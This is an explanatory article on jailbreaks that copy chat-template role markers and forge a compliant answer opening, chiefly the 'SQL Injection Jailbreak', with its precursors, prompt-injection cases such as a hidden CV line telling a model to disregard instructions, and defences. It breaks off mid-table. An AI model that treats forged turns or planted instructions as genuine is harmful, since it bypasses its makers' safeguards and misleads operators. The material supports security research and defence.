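# Jailbreaks that insert copied role markers as separators into prompts, and why they work

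## How a chat model's input is put together

A chat model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a language model trained to hold a conversation. Before the model runs, software joins the operator's instructions, the user's message and a cue to start answering into a single text, and the model only continues that text. The user still sees the conversation as separate messages on the screen.

Some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content its makers trained it to refuse) exploit this arrangement. The attacker types a copy of the cue into the user's message, followed by the beginning of a willing answer, where the model's own words would normally go. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the best-known attack of this kind in *SQL Injection Jailbreak*. They named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as part of a command. Their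 attack works because of how software builds the model's input and what the model learned about such text in training.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with a number, its token ID. The list of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary, which is built in advance by an algorithm, often byte-pair encoding. In the example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Spaces are part of the tokens, so "red" at the start of a text and "red" after a space can get different IDs. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The model then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers)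 for each ID and starts its computation from those vectors.

A chat model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Mistral AI's documentation page *Boundaries and Token Healing* uses the fragment "Hello, how are", for which a likely next token is "you". Software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop".

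The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For an answer made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{input}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{input},\, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the input asks for a river in France and the model answers "The Loire." in four tokens: "The", " Lo", "ire" and ".". If the tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.98 and 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 0.18, the product of the four. The third probability is so high because "ire" is almost certain to follow " Lo". In longer answers too, the opening words shift the probabilities of everything after them.

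The formula has no term for who wrote an earlier token. Given the same sequence, the model assigns the same probabilities to what comes next, whether it produced "The Lo" itself or somebody typed it. Developers use this to "prefill" answers. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the openly available models, explains how a developer who wants output in the data format JSON can write the first few characters of the JSON and let the model continue from there.

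### The five parts

Zhao and colleagues divide a conversation with one question and one answer into five parts. With a harmless request they look like this:

| Part | Symbol | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | $T_s$ | "You are a helpful kitchen assistant." | The model's owner, or the developer of an application |
| User prefix | $T_{up}$ | A marker that opens the user's turn | Fixed format |
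| User message | $T_u$ | "How long does a soft-boiled egg take?" | The user |
| Answer marker | $T_{ap}$ | [MARKER], a placeholder for the string that opens the model's turn | Fixed format |
| Answer | $T_a$ | "About six minutes." | The model |

The "input" in the formula is the first four parts joined end to end, $T_s + T_{up} + T_u + T_{ap}$, and the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ make up $T_a$. The user controls only $T_u$. This assumes a hosted service, where the operator's software joins the parts. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can write any of the five parts directly, including the start of the answer.

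The fixed format is called the chat template. The strings in it that show whose turn begins or ends are role markers. One of these, the answer marker, tells the model to begin its answer. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. For example, after the question about the soft-boiled egg, the model might add "And a hard-boiled one?".

Role markers get their effect from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model is trained on many conversations in one template and learns what tends to follow each marker. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers. Either would perform far worse with the wrong markers.

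Some templates have no separate string before the answer, so the marker that closes the user's message also marks where the answer begins. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat that closing marker as the answer marker for Meta's Llama 2 and for Mistral's model.

The five-part split leaves out the earlier turns of a longer conversation, which the software sends again each time in the same template. A genuine input can therefore contain several answer markers, each followed by an earlier answer except the last, which has nothing after it. This matters for copied markers because chat models routinely process inputs with an answer marker in the middle of the text, followed by an answer.

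### Reserved tokens and ordinary text

A template can write its role markers in ordinary text. Vicuna, an early open chat model, puts a plain English word for the speaker before each turn, according to the documentation of FastChat, the software project behind it. The first Mistral models used short bracketed strings, which the tokeniser might split into three tokens like any other text. The weakness of this design, as Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains, is that nothing stops users from typing the same strings into their messages.

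A template can instead mark roles with reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries kept for role markers and other control uses. Many writers call these special tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as having structural rather than linguistic meaning. The tokeniser never splits them or merges them with neighbouring text. Templates can also mix reserved tokens with ordinary text. Vicuna's template, for example, starts each turn with ordinary words and puts a reserved end-of-text token after each answer.

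All of Mistral's tokenisers after the first use reserved tokens, and the company gives security as one of its reasons. If a marker exists only as an ID, users can't type it, provided the software that encodes their messages never converts the marker's written form into that ID, but in practice it often does. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) examined the tokenisers of 256 widely downloaded chat models whose templates contain at least one reserved token. With default settings, every tokeniser turned a marker string inside a user's message into the reserved ID.

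The server determines how a typed role marker is converted into tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the same twelve characters can reach one model as either a single reserved token or six ordinary ones, while the operator's logs show identical text in both cases. An attacker with only a text box can choose the characters but not the token IDs.

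Even a genuine reserved token is one more vector in the sequence, though possibly a very influential one. *LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language for model inputs, notes that the network separates roles only through statistical behaviour it learned in training.

### Refusal training, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A chat model is trained in at least two stages, according to *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defending applications against planted instructions. First, a base model learns to predict the next token. Then its makers fine-tune it to follow instructions, hold a dialogue and respect safety guidelines. This fine-tuning includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

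The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Trainers show the model requests with the answers they want, including refusals, and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and trainers adjust the chat model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a scoring model, and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

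These methods all change the probabilities in the product formula, but none adds a separate check that inspects requests and blocks them. An operator can add such a check outside the model by using a second model to screen prompts and answers. A refusal is an answer that training has made probable after a certain kind of text, normally text in the proper template that ends with the real answer marker. So arranging the same elements differently could conceivably make the refusal improbable again.

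A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce output it was trained to refuse. Most jailbreaks work through wording, with the attacker setting up a role-play, disguising the request in a code or arguing for it persuasively (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, *MetaBreak*, 2025). Copying role markers works on the structure of the input instead, although an attacker can combine it with any of these methods.

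Forged role markers appear in both jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people often confuse. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two parties, a provider who has trained the model to refuse certain things and a user who tries to defeat that training. Prompt injection involves three, because a developer has built an application on the model and the application processes text from somebody else.

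One example is a program that asks a model to rate job applicants' CVs from 1 to 10. An applicant adds a line, in type too small for a person to notice, telling the model to disregard its instructions and print 10. Printing 10 is harmless in itself, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent the attack. The attack succeeds because the model follows an instruction from a source that has no authority to give one.

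The distinction matters because some of the most careful experiments on role markers concern prompt injection, and their results may not fully apply to jailbreaks. Zhan and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which wrapping a planted instruction in the model's own chat template raised its success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for models that use software tools. This is good evidence that forged markers make a model more likely to follow an instruction, but weaker evidence that they overcome refusals, because a model may accept a forged turn as genuine and still decline the request in it.

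### How researchers count a success

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a person or program judges that the attack worked. If it works on 45 of 50 requests, the rate is 90%. Zhao and colleagues tested defences on a set of 50 requests, so a different result on one request changes the rate by two percentage points.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge. A keyword judge searches the answer for refusal phrases from a fixed list and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The list that Zhao and colleagues used includes obvious refusals such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "I understand", which could also open a compliant answer. A model judge is a language model that classifies the answer by whether it is harmful or fulfils the request. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI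 model. They gave it both the request and the answer, but asked whether the answer contained anything potentially harmful, dangerous, illegal, unethical or negative, which is a broader question than whether the answer would help anyone carry out the request.

A model might answer a test request for dangerous instructions with "Sure, here is a guide. First, gather what you need. Next, follow the steps in order. Finally, check your work." A keyword judge would record a success because the reply contains no refusal phrase, while a model judge that looks for harmful content would record a failure because it contains nothing harmful. The judges can also disagree the other way, when an answer opens with an apology and then complies in full.

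Zhao and colleagues also report a harmful score, a rating from 1 to 5 (most harmful) that GPT-4o-mini gives each answer after reading it alongside the request. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, the score distinguishes an empty guide from a detailed one. But they publish it mostly as an average, and an average of 3 could mean that every answer scored 3 or that half scored 1 and half scored 5.

Scoring a prompt injection experiment does not require judging whether the output is harmful. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output contains the string specified in the planted instruction, and Zhan and colleagues if the model calls the tool the attacker named.

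## What the attack inserts, and where

An attacker can type a copied answer marker into the user's message, followed by the first words of a willing answer, but the operator's software still adds the real answer marker after everything the user typed. The model therefore receives a request, the copied marker, a few words of an answer, and then the real marker with nothing after it. In training, a marker at the end of the text meant that a new answer starts there, and a new answer could just as well start with a refusal. Much of the method in SQL Injection Jailbreak is meant to deal with that last marker.

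### The three aims

The attacker inserts a copied role marker above the real answer marker, followed by a forged opening, which is a compliant first sentence written to look like the model's own. The copied marker serves as the apparent start of the answer. This is meant to make the real marker look like part of an answer already under way, so that the model continues it. Zhao and colleagues call this "commenting out" the real marker, a phrase from database programming.

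In the notation of the five-part input, the attacker fills the user message $T_u$ with the request $T_{hi}$, some text $T_{bap}$ that leads up to the copied marker, the copied marker $T'_{ap}$ itself and the forged opening $T_{ip}$. The goal is to choose $T_{bap}$ and $T_{ip}$ so that the wanted continuation $T_{hc}$ becomes as probable as possible:

$$\max_{T_{bap},\,T_{ip}}\; p\big(T_{hc} \mid T_s + T_{up} + \underbrace{T_{hi} + T_{bap} + T'_{ap} + T_{ip}}_{\text{typed by the attacker}} + T_{ap}\big)$$

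(The printed formula has $T_u$ where the user prefix $T_{up}$ belongs. This is evidently a slip, since the paper's formula for the finished prompt has $T_{up}$.)

Zhao and colleagues assemble the prompt from a few standard pieces without computing this maximum, and hope that the probability is high enough. This makes the attack faster to prepare than GCG, a well-known jailbreak that uses the model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the request. In their tests on Llama 2, GCG took almost twenty minutes on average to prepare one prompt, while SQL Injection Jailbreak took 11 seconds.

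### The pieces in order

Here is the layout with a harmless question. The model would answer this question anyway, so the example shows only where things go.

| Piece | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Attacker | "How long does a soft-boiled egg take?" |
| Pattern rule | Attacker | An instruction that the answer must contain [MARKER] every few words |
| Copied marker | Attacker | [MARKER] |
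| Forged opening | Attacker | "Sure, here is how [MARKER] long to boil an [MARKER] egg:" |
| List number | Attacker | "1." |
| Real answer marker | Operator's software | [MARKER] |

The pattern rule is an instruction in plain language. Chat models often get formatting instructions, such as to use bullet points or to answer in French, and this one also makes a marker in the middle of an answer seem normal. The forged opening follows the rule too, so by the time the real marker arrives, the text already contains several markers that interrupt a sentence without ending it. The attacker hopes the model will treat the real marker as one more interruption. It is far from clear that the attack depends on the rule, since Zhao and colleagues got the same success rate without it on three of the five open models in their component tests.

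The copied marker after the rule is identical to the copies inside the opening but serves a different purpose. It sits between the attacker's instructions and the supposed answer, where a genuine answer marker would be in a conversation.

Zhao and colleagues found that "Sure, here is" alone was too weak as a forged opening, so they had the target model write a general-purpose opening with a blank in it and filled the blank with the subject of each request. They assumed that an opening in the model's own style would lead more readily to a full answer. Several of the sample openings they worked from also contain a disclaimer, such as a statement that the scenario is hypothetical. Presenting a request as fiction is an old jailbreak that doesn't depend on role markers, so a successful attack doesn't by itself show that the markers were responsible.

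The list number comes from research on models that accept images, where attackers had found that including "1." or "2." in the picture helped. Language models often number their answers, and the most likely text after an empty list number is the content of that item. Zhao and colleagues call the number a "jailbreak trigger", but it is ordinary text, and nobody deliberately trained the model to give a particular response to it.

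### What the attacker must know, and what happens after a refusal

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can write only in the user's message and knows only the order of the parts in the input and the exact string of the answer marker. The attacker doesn't need the weights or the system prompt. With an open model, the order and the marker are easy to find because the chat template comes with the model's files.

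Closed models are harder to attack because the attacker may not know which template they use. The first version of the paper left them out for this reason. The version Zhao and colleagues published in July 2025, in the *Findings* series of the Association for Computational Linguistics, adds models from OpenAI and the Doubao series. For these models, they had to rely on Microsoft's documentation or trial and error, and they remained unsure which template some of the models use. They list the attack's dependence on the template as a limitation.

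The attacker also has to see the model's answers, because the method includes retries. After each refusal, the attacker spaces the markers in the rule and the forged opening further apart and resubmits the request. In the last variant, the rule specifies markers at random places and the forged opening contains none, which leaves a single copied marker as the apparent start of the answer. A success rate measured this way is the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts works, so it will be higher than the rate for a single prompt.

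Following the pattern rule can cut the model's answer short. In Llama 3.1, the answer marker begins with the same token that ends the model's turn. If the model follows the rule and starts to produce a marker in the middle of its answer, the software treats that token as a signal to stop. Zhao and colleagues then delete the stop token and feed the unfinished answer back in for the model to continue.

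The paper's formula for this step puts the unfinished answer after the real answer marker, which is outside the user's message. The step therefore requires more access than the paper first assumes the attacker has. Only someone who runs the model locally, or whose operator allows prefilling, can carry it out as written.

### Two common misreadings

In SQL Injection Jailbreak, the forbidden request comes first and stays whole, so a filter that searches the user's message for a particular word in the request would still find it. The markers serve as separators throughout the forged opening and the answer that the pattern rule demands, rather than breaking up the request to hide it from the model or a filter.

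The forged opening restates the request in another grammatical form, as "how long to boil an egg" does in the table, and markers can fall in the middle of this restatement. This may be where the confusion starts. But the markers fall only between words, and the original request still appears undivided a few lines above.

The "key" in the paper belongs to Self-Reminder-Key, a defence that Zhao and colleagues propose against their own attack. The defender uses the key to draw random tokens, which the defender's software places after the user's message to disturb the pattern. The attacker is not supposed to know the key, and the attack itself uses no secret string to unlock the model.

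### Where the idea came from

Three groups published papers on role markers in June 2024, and by the end of that month nearly every part of the attack was in print.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, started from a different method. Few-shot jailbreaking puts several invented exchanges before the real request, each with a harmful question and a full answer, and the model tends to continue the pattern. This had almost no success against Llama 2. Zheng and colleagues suspected that a model is prone to start generating after an answer marker, so they placed copies of that marker between the question and answer in each example, and between the steps of the example answers. A program then swapped examples in and out and kept the changes that made the desired first word of the real answer more probable.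 With the added markers and this search, the attack worked on Llama 2 most of the time.

This is the closest precursor to attacks that place markers throughout an answer, but the answers it interrupts belong to other questions. The attacker doesn't write the start of an answer to the real request, and the model has to pick up the pattern from examples because no rule states it. The search also needs the model's scores for possible first words, which someone with only a text box doesn't get.

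Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, supplied the general diagnosis. Fine-tuning ties the model to a chat template, but nothing ties the user to it. They described two ways to exploit this. In a "format mismatch" attack the user changes the role markers or leaves them out. In a "message overflow" attack the user writes past the end of the user's turn and into the space reserved for the model, so that the input becomes

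$$T_s + T_{up} + T_u + T_{ap} + s,$$

where $s$ is the beginning of the wanted answer. No marker follows $s$, and the model just continues it. This is the prefilling that some developers use for JSON, put to another purpose, and it avoids the difficulty of the last marker altogether. It works only for someone who controls the raw input or whose provider allows prefilling.

To check the idea, Jiang and colleagues lengthened $s$ from zero to nine tokens for 50 requests and found that the average probability of a given harmful answer rose. For format mismatch, they report that leaving out all the role markers multiplied the probability of the wanted answer by about $10^{10}$. But a long text can start with a tiny probability, so an answer could go from one in $10^{15}$ to one in $10^{5}$ and still almost never appear. The number of harmful answers, which rose on all eight models they tested,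 is better evidence that the weakness matters.

*Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) moved the forgery into the user's message, where an ordinary user can put it. The attacker knows only the marker that separates the user's text from the model's. They write the request, then a copy of that marker, then an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by the subject of the request. An attacker can use this alone or add it to another jailbreak. When Zhou and colleagues added it to four existing jailbreaks, the average success rate of each one rose.

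Virtual Context describes software adding a genuine marker after the user's text, but its attack has no component to deal with that marker. The attack often worked anyway, which is a first sign that the genuine marker may be less of an obstacle than the design of SQL Injection Jailbreak implies.

Tests on closed models raise a similar doubt about how much the copied marker matters. Zhou and colleagues didn't know the right string for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they used one that OpenAI had documented for the much older GPT-2. Success rates still rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and jailbreak. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not use that string as a role marker, the forged opening probably caused most of the increase.

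Zhao and colleagues combine these pieces. Virtual Context already places the copied marker and the forged opening inside the user's message. The few-shot attack already repeats markers, but Zhao and colleagues repeat them throughout the supposed answer to the attacker's own request. None of the three earlier attacks includes the explicit pattern rule or the attempt to neutralise the real marker.

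Zhao and colleagues grant that earlier papers had noticed the effect of special tokens in jailbreaks, but say that those papers had not recognised the construction of the input as an exploitable weakness. That claim is hard to maintain, because Jiang and colleagues had already described the weakness in almost those terms and named it ChatBug. The bibliography of Zhao and colleagues' published paper includes both of the other June papers but not *ChatBug*. Later, *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) used a program to vary the role markers and other parts of the template in search of combinations that defeat refusals.

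### Attacks with similar names or looks

Some jailbreaks split up the request itself. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) describes a program that inserts spaces into words, so that "marmalade" might become "mar ma lade". A person can still read the word easily, but the tokeniser turns it into different tokens. The program looks for the positions where a space most weakens the model's tendency to begin with a refusal.

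A different attack inserts blanks inside the words of the request. The attacker needs no role marker and doesn't forge an answer. A quick summary can make the two attacks sound the same, because both use separators and depend on how text becomes tokens. A service that stripped every copied marker from its users' messages would stop the copied-marker attack in its usual form, but not this one.

Because of its name, the "SQL Injection Jailbreak" also gets confused with a jailbreak that phrases its request in SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. That jailbreak, described in *Making Them a Malicious Database* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), breaks a question into the thing wanted, a description of it and the kind of source that might contain it, then arranges these parts as a query. The question about the egg would become a command to select the cooking time from a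 cookbook where the dish is a soft-boiled egg.

The model interprets the query and answers in prose, without using a database. Zou and colleagues think the query gets past refusals because refusal training uses requests in ordinary language. They got similar results with other programming languages, so SQL isn't essential to their method. By contrast, the prompts in SQL Injection Jailbreak contain no SQL.

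"Structure" is also ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues call their attack a "structural disaster" in their paper's subtitle, meaning that it exploits the chat template. In *StructuralSleight*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2024) use the word for the layout of the request itself. They write the request into one field of a tree, a flowchart, a table or a JSON file, leave other fields blank and ask the model to complete them. This leaves the chat template around the message unchanged. They think the attack works because such layouts are rare in training data, so refusal training may not carry over to them.

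Finally, an attacker can carry out real SQL injection through a chatbot. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) examines web applications built with LangChain, a toolkit that connects language models to other software. A visitor asks a question in plain language, the model turns it into an SQL command, and the application runs the command on its database and returns the result to the model, which writes the answer. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) takes an example from this research in which a visitor asks for the whole table of users. The visitor gets the data if the application has permission to read every table and runs whatever the model writes.

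The attacker can also plant text in the database for later. One such record contains an instruction to report that there are no job postings, and a chatbot that retrieves it may give that answer to the next person who asks about vacancies.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian place the flaw in the application, which trusts commands that a stranger has influenced, and treat the model as the channel that carries those commands. As with the doctored CV, refusal training has little effect here, because listing the rows of a table is harmless in itself.

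## How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

SQL Injection Jailbreak is named by analogy with SQL injection, though it doesn't involve a database. The analogy is worth testing because programmers have known for years how to prevent SQL injection, and if the two attacks work in the same way, the same kind of fix should work on chat models.

### The login query

Take a website that asks for a login name, a password and a PIN. Halfond, Viegas and Orso, in *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures*, a survey from 2006, use a program that joins whatever the visitor types to the fixed pieces of a database command. For a visitor called doe, the result is:

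```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='doe' AND pass='secret' AND pin=123
```

This query returns the accounts of the user whose name, password and PIN all match. The database uses the quotation marks to find where each piece of typed text starts and ends.

Now suppose somebody types `doe' --` as the login name and leaves the other boxes empty:

```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='doe' --' AND pass='' AND pin=
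```

The typed quotation mark ends the login name early, so whatever follows it counts as part of the command. The two hyphens are SQL's comment symbol, and the database ignores everything after them on the line. That includes the password and PIN checks, so the visitor gets doe's accounts without knowing either. In Halfond and colleagues' version, the attacker also adds a condition that is always true, `1=1`, and gets everybody's accounts.

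A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents this. The program first sends the command with placeholders where the typed text would go:

```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login=? AND pass=? AND pin=?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it receives the visitor's text, which it then uses as values to compare. If the visitor tries `doe' --` again, the database looks for a user with that name, quotation mark and hyphens included, and finds nobody.

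### The case for the comparison

Before anyone published the jailbreak, OpenAI warned in its description of ChatML, an early chat template, that writing a conversation as one raw string allows injections "similar to SQL injections". An unofficial copy by edwardzjl, *openai's chat markup language* (2023), preserves the wording, and Robust Intelligence's *Prompt injection attack on GPT-4* quotes it.

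When a tokeniser turns marker strings in its input into reserved tokens, it creates vulnerabilities that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called "equivalent to SQL injection attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*). Karpathy was criticising a specific programming habit, and the comparison is useful for that purpose because it helps developers see where to look for the mistake.

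Zhao and colleagues extend the comparison to the comment symbol, so that each part of the login attack has a counterpart in theirs:

| Login form | Chat model |
|---|---|
| The programmer's fixed command | The chat template |
| The login name a visitor types | The user's message |
| The quotation mark that ends the name early | The copied marker that seems to end the user's turn |
| The condition the attacker adds | The forged opening |
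| The comment symbol | The pattern rule, with the markers in the forged opening |
| The checks after the comment symbol | The real answer marker |

The top half of the table holds up much better than the bottom half.

### Commands and data share one channel

Sample code in Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* shows how close the resemblance can be. A short function takes each message, puts role markers around it and adds it to one long string, just as the login program does with names and passwords. Microsoft recommends that developers stop users from including special tokens in their input and check that each prompt is well formed, but the sample function does neither. (Microsoft has since retired the model version that the page covers.)

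In *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, Ding (2025) gives the same diagnosis, "Mixing Control & Data", for a different attack. Ding crashed Ollama, a program for running models, by sending a text message that contained the marker strings for an image but no image. This attack is probably closer to SQL injection than any jailbreak is, because the crash involved an out-of-bounds memory access, which suggests that conventional software acted on the markers by a fixed rule.

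In SQL injection, the login program mixes commands and data in a string, but the database's parser then sorts that string into commands and values, even if the attacker's input makes it sort them wrongly. A language model has no such step, so the typed text and the template stay in one sequence of tokens for the whole computation.

SQL injection also differs in that nobody is supposed to put a command in a login box, so any command that arrives there is an attack, whereas a chat model's user is supposed to give it instructions. The pattern rule is an instruction the user is entitled to give, and only the forged answer is presented as coming from somebody else.

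### The attacker can type the structural symbols

Anyone can type a quotation mark, and a website can't simply ban it because, as Halfond and colleagues point out, names like O'Brian contain one. Programmers can instead escape typed quotation marks, which means encoding them so that the database treats them as ordinary characters.

The equivalent for a chat model is to encode a typed marker as several ordinary tokens and keep the reserved token for the operator's software. Willison notes that Hugging Face's library has had a setting for this since August 2023, but that many programs don't encode markers this way. The later survey of 256 tokenisers suggests little had changed by 2026.

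Escaping is also harder when a template marks roles with ordinary text, as Vicuna's does. Its answer marker could easily occur in a pasted interview. The marker has no reserved token, so the software can't give the operator's copy one token ID and the user's copy another. Instead, it would have to alter or remove the user's text.

The comparison is weaker for inexact copies. A database recognises only the exact comment symbol, and a misspelt one does nothing except perhaps cause an error. But Zhao and colleagues found that an inexact copy of the role marker worked better than an exact one on GPT-3.5. As scored by the keyword judge, the inexact copy succeeded on all 50 test requests and the exact copy on only 10% of them, apparently because the service filtered the exact marker.

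The inexact copy may have succeeded for either of two reasons, neither of which has a parallel in SQL injection. The model may have treated something similar to a marker as a marker, which would fit a system that learned its markers from examples. Or the jailbreak may have worked mainly because of the forged opening, with the marker contributing little.

### Some input cancels what follows

This is where the comparison is weakest. For a database command $c$ and any text $r$ later on the same line, the comment symbol guarantees that

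$$\text{result}(c + \texttt{--} + r) = \text{result}(c).$$

It doesn't matter what $r$ contains, because the parser throws it away before the command runs. To cancel the real answer marker in the same sense, the attacker would need

$$p(T_{hc} \mid U + T_{ap}) = p(T_{hc} \mid U),$$

where $U$ is everything before the real marker and $T_{hc}$ is the continuation the attacker wants. Nothing in a language model guarantees this. The real marker's tokens enter the computation like all the others. The attacker can try to make the left side large, but has no symbol that removes $T_{ap}$ from the input.

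Attackers have to retry with different spacings, which also shows that a copied role marker works only with some probability. If an SQL comment symbol worked only at some spacings, that would be a fault in the database.

The attacker wants the model to treat the real marker as part of the answer, so "commenting out" describes the aim poorly. Quotation marks in SQL have a similar effect, since two hyphens inside a quoted piece of text are just two hyphens. A closer comparison is therefore an attacker who leaves a quotation open, so that the programmer's own symbols end up inside it as text. But a database decides by rule which symbols are inside the quotation, whereas a model only becomes more or less likely to continue as if the marker were content.

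A larger problem is that the comment symbol in the login query removes a security measure, the password check, while the jailbreak tries to get rid of the real answer marker, which checks nothing. The model's tendency to refuse comes from its weights, which nothing typed into a message can delete, so the model could still refuse even if the marker vanished. The forged opening is more likely the part of the attack that defeats refusals. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' component tests, where removing the opening lowered the average success rate by 36.8 percentage points, against 6.8 for removing the pattern rule and the copied marker after it.

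### Separating the channels cures the fault

Even in databases, separating commands from data prevents injection only if no later code joins them again. Halfond and colleagues called prepared statements a "pseudo-remedy" unless programmers apply them rigorously. Their example is a stored procedure, a routine kept inside the database, that receives the login name and password as separate values but then joins them into a command string, so the same attack still works.

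Separating instructions from user text is a serious difficulty for chat models because they process both as one sequence. Careful encoding can create a real boundary by keeping the user's text from producing reserved tokens. But the model still has to tell reserved tokens from the user's tokens within the sequence, and it can do so only by what it learned in training. StruQ, a defence against planted instructions, tries to build something like a prepared statement by training the model to respect the boundary, but training can only make violations less likely.

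Halfond and colleagues also describe defences that use a secret key, which resemble the Self-Reminder-Key defence. SQLGuard and SQLCheck use a key to mark where the user's input begins and ends, then check whether that input has changed the structure of the command. SQLrand replaces the command words with randomised ones, so an attacker who types the usual words produces an invalid command, which the database rejects.

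All of these database tools, like Self-Reminder-Key, depend on the attacker not knowing the key, but they use it to enforce a rule, while Self-Reminder-Key uses it to disturb a pattern. An operator can't easily copy SQLrand, because a model learns its role markers in training and would not recognize a new set for each conversation.

When a login form uses a prepared statement, an attempted SQL injection ends in a failed login. A perfect boundary between user text and model text would protect a chat model less completely. It would prevent users from forging the model's answers, but they could still send the harmful request in an ordinary message. The model would still have to refuse that request, and the boundary would not affect the many jailbreaks that work through wording alone.

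### The appeal to second-order injection

Zhao and colleagues compare their attack with a variant of SQL injection called second-order injection, citing Halfond and colleagues. In their account, an attacker who can type only into the password box uses the comment symbol to change another user's password.

The example that Halfond and colleagues give is different. A visitor registers under the name `admin' --`. The website escapes the quotation mark properly and stores the name, and nothing happens. Later the visitor asks to change their own password. The program fetches the stored name and joins it to a new command:

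```
UPDATE users SET password='newpwd' WHERE userName='admin' --' AND password='oldpwd'
```

The comment symbol removes the check on the old password, and the database changes the administrator's password to one the visitor has chosen. The harmful text is the stored user name, and the visitor types only ordinary text into the password boxes.

The delay makes this "second-order". NGS Software's *Second-order Code Injection Attacks* likewise describes code that an attacker stores to be executed later. A comment symbol typed into a password box and executed at once would be first-order injection. The jailbreak is first-order in the same sense, because the copied markers take effect in the input that contains them.

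The mistake doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, since a comment symbol works the same way in both kinds of injection. But some attacks on applications built around models match second-order injection better, such as the planted database record about job postings. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also construct a scenario in which a forged web request puts false information into an assistant's long-term memory, where it can influence later conversations.

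The website in the second-order injection example cleaned its input when the visitor registered, but this didn't help because the danger arose when another part of the program reused the stored name. Similarly, a chat service that cleans only the message box could miss a marker string that arrives later from a stored document.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's objection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known case against the comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C calls the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix, and security staff who believe prompt injection is the same sort of problem will expect a similar one. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had itself suggested two years earlier that prompt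 injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

David C's post concerns prompt injection, and only some of his reasons apply to jailbreaks, but the main one applies fully. He argues that a database treats instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. Attempts to detect planted instructions, or to train models to prioritise genuine ones, impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. This is true whether the text comes from a stranger's CV or from the user, and it makes OpenAI's early hope that labelling the source of each piece of text might "eventually solve injections" look optimistic.

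His conclusion that there may never be a complete fix applies to only part of the problem with copied markers. Ordinary software converts typed strings into reserved tokens before the model runs, and programmers can fix that conversion as firmly as they fixed the login form. They can't use the same kind of fix for the model's response to a forged opening in plain words.

David C is also wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. This concern applies less to role markers because a template has only a few for a filter to look for. However, the result on GPT-3.5 shows that an exact list isn't enough.

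Of his reasons, his proposed replacement for the comparison transfers worst. He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. The remedy is to limit what the model can do. For example, a model processing a stranger's email should have no more access to tools than the stranger would.

Limiting a model's privileges to those of its user is good advice for an assistant that can send money or delete files. It achieves little against a plain jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and wants harmful text, which the model can write without any tools.

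## Do the separators cancel the real answer marker?

Ablations are more informative than a high success rate about whether the copied markers cancel the real answer marker. These experiments remove one component of an attack at a time and measure how much worse it performs. A high success rate can't confirm cancellation, because the forged opening might be strong enough to work despite the real marker.

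### Removing the pieces one at a time

Zhao and colleagues ran their ablation on five small open models, with 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Removed | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | DeepSeek | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
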